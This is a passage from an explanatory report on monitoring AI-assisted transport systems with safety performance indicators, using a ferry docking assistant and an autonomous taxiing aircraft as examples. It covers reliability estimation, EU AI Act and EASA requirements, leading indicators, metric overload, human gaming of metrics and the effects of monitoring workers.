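A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, but a company may also want to know how confident it should be in a claim. Denney and Pai show how to calculate this for an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. One safeguard is supposed to disengage the network when its estimates become unreliable. In 32 flight tests the safeguard works 24 times, so the estimate of its reliability is 24/32, or 0.75. In service, the operator relaxes the safeguard so that aircraft clear the runway sooner, and it then fails in four of ten taxi runs. The updated estimate adds the new results to the old ones:

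(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.71

In a model of how all the safeguards work together, this raises the risk of running off the side of the runway by about 49%, but the risk category stays at "low". If the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk reaches about 15 times its approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway. The figures are illustrative, but the pattern, known as "practical drift", is common. An organisation relaxes its safety margins one at a time, performance improves, nothing bad happens, and everyone concludes that the margins were unnecessary.

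The calculation also has a weakness. After the change, the safeguard worked in only 60% of taxi runs, but the estimate hardly moved because it still counted the 32 earlier tests. Those tests covered different settings, so they arguably deserve much less weight.

Herd and Heinemann avoid this slow response with the rule from their traffic-cone example, which cuts confidence at every violation. A rule this sensitive could lead a company to switch its system on and off repeatedly, so they suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists. Waiting would suit a gradual change in the ferry's distance errors, but not the lowering of the ramp while the ferry is moving, where one violation is enough reason to act.

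Another approach is conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad use. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence compatible with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new area. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area provide as much evidence as about 120 in the new one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, counting the 1,000 old ones raises confidence from 84% to about 90%.

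So experience on one ferry route should count on another, but for much less. The reduction in the example may even be too small for some ferry routes. Difficult situations were rarer in the example's new area than in the old one (9% of scenarios compared with 14%), but they would become more common for a company moving its assistant from a sheltered harbour to an exposed one.

### What European rules require

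The EU AI Act legally requires some of this monitoring for AI that it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan, and must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Organisations that use the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers before introducing it in their workplace, and assign trained and competent people to oversee it. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

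These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act mostly applies indirectly to cars, aircraft and marine equipment. The EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the separate rules for those products. The docking assistant might therefore never be directly subject to the monitoring duties. Software that evaluates captains' behaviour probably would be, because the Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers among its high-risk uses.

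Aviation has more specific guidance. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Under the paper, an applicant should assess whether users could lose skills, plan training to prevent this, and identify the data it will record to keep assessing safety once the system is in service. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Neither the Act nor the concept paper sets a maximum workload or a minimum standard of unaided skill, so the organisation decides those thresholds.

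### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

The evidence that indicators predict serious harm is mixed. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate predicts bowel cancer in their patients, but the link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California than in Virginia. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

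A leading indicator is more credible when it measures a step on the way to the accident. A ferry can't hit the quay fast without approaching it fast, whereas the number of safety posters in the crew room has no such connection with a collision. The company can also test the link using events more common than severe accidents, such as hard contacts. Suppose that 11 of the year's 22 hard contacts followed one of the 1,095 fast approaches. About 1% of fast approaches would then have ended in a hard contact, about 200 times the rate of 0.005% for other dockings. If none of the 22 had followed a fast approach, the company would need a different indicator.

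This test can't show that fast approaches predict deaths, because a death might have another cause, such as a fall from the ramp. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to detect gaps like this. One records any loss that occurs without a violation of the lower-level SPIs, so the existing set gave no warning. Another detects violations that continue after the company has responded to them. These checks are sensible, but they have yet to be validated in practice, and the first works only after someone has been hurt. For the rarest accidents, the case for a leading indicator still depends mainly on understanding how the accident would happen.

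### Too many metrics

Every metric takes time to collect and sometimes raises a false alarm. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, ten metrics will produce about one a year and 100 will produce about one a month. People will soon treat those alarms the way maintainers treated the F-35's fault codes.

*Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that irrelevant indicators draw attention away from safety and lead managers to run an organisation by its numbers. It suggests that small and medium-sized companies may need very few indicators, or none. The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators For Industry* allows a company to start with a few priority areas and expand as it gains experience.

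It is better to cut metrics by their use than to aim for a particular number, because a small set can leave a hazard without any measure. The ferry company can drop a metric if nobody can name a decision that would change when it crosses its threshold. If the company could keep only four of its ten metrics, a reasonable choice would be fast approaches, early ramp-lowerings, late detections of small boats and takeover time, since they cover the four hazards it started with. Another of the meta-SPIs could show when the set has become unmanageable, by recording when new violations of an SPI arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones.

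### Gaming

People change their behaviour when a number affects their pay or reputation, and some of the changes improve only the number. The F-35 programme's reliability figure, which was a contract measure, rose partly because the programme reclassified failures. On the ferries, a technician could recalibrate the motion sensor so that fewer contacts count as hard, or a deckhand could press the all-clear button early so that the ramp never seems to come down too soon. Both could be acting honestly, because the sensor may have been too sensitive and the deckhand may have seen that the ferry had stopped.

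The company can make its metrics harder to game by measuring the same thing in two ways. Repair records for the rubber fenders on the quay would show heavy contacts that the sensor missed, and video would show whether the ferry was still moving when the deckhand pressed the button. If the company changes a definition, it should recalculate the figures for earlier years, as the F-35 programme could have done. It should also not tie bonuses to SPIs, so that captains keep reporting hard contacts.

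Pairing metrics also makes them harder to manipulate. If docking time is paired with approach speed, for example, an operator who shortens docking by rushing will record higher approach speeds. But a pair doesn't help if people can manipulate both numbers, and a company under enough pressure can always redefine a metric to make its results look better. An outside reviewer with access to the raw logs protects against this better than any particular metric.

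### Harm from monitoring operators

Cameras that watch a captain's eyes may help prevent accidents, but they can also make the job worse. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), Ravid, White and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers. They found that monitoring increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes when their employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Most of this research concerns monitoring to manage performance, so monitoring for safety may still help, but the findings suggest that a company should collect as little data about its workers as it can.

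Sampling reduces the intrusion considerably. If reviewers watch 400 randomly chosen dockings a month, about 2% of the total, and captains look away for too long in 20% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large change across the fleet. Each of the 80 captains averages only five reviewed dockings, too few to rank individuals, which is an advantage here. The company can delete the video after review and measure takeover times in a simulator, where captains know someone is measuring them.

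The company should agree the rules with the captains before it installs the cameras, and keep the results out of disciplinary decisions except in cases of deliberate misconduct. The AI Act already bans most AI that infers workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, so the company could still use a fatigue detector. But if captains learn that the detector's warnings lead to lost shifts, they may wear sunglasses or stop admitting that they are tired, leaving the company knowing less about fatigue than before it bought the cameras.
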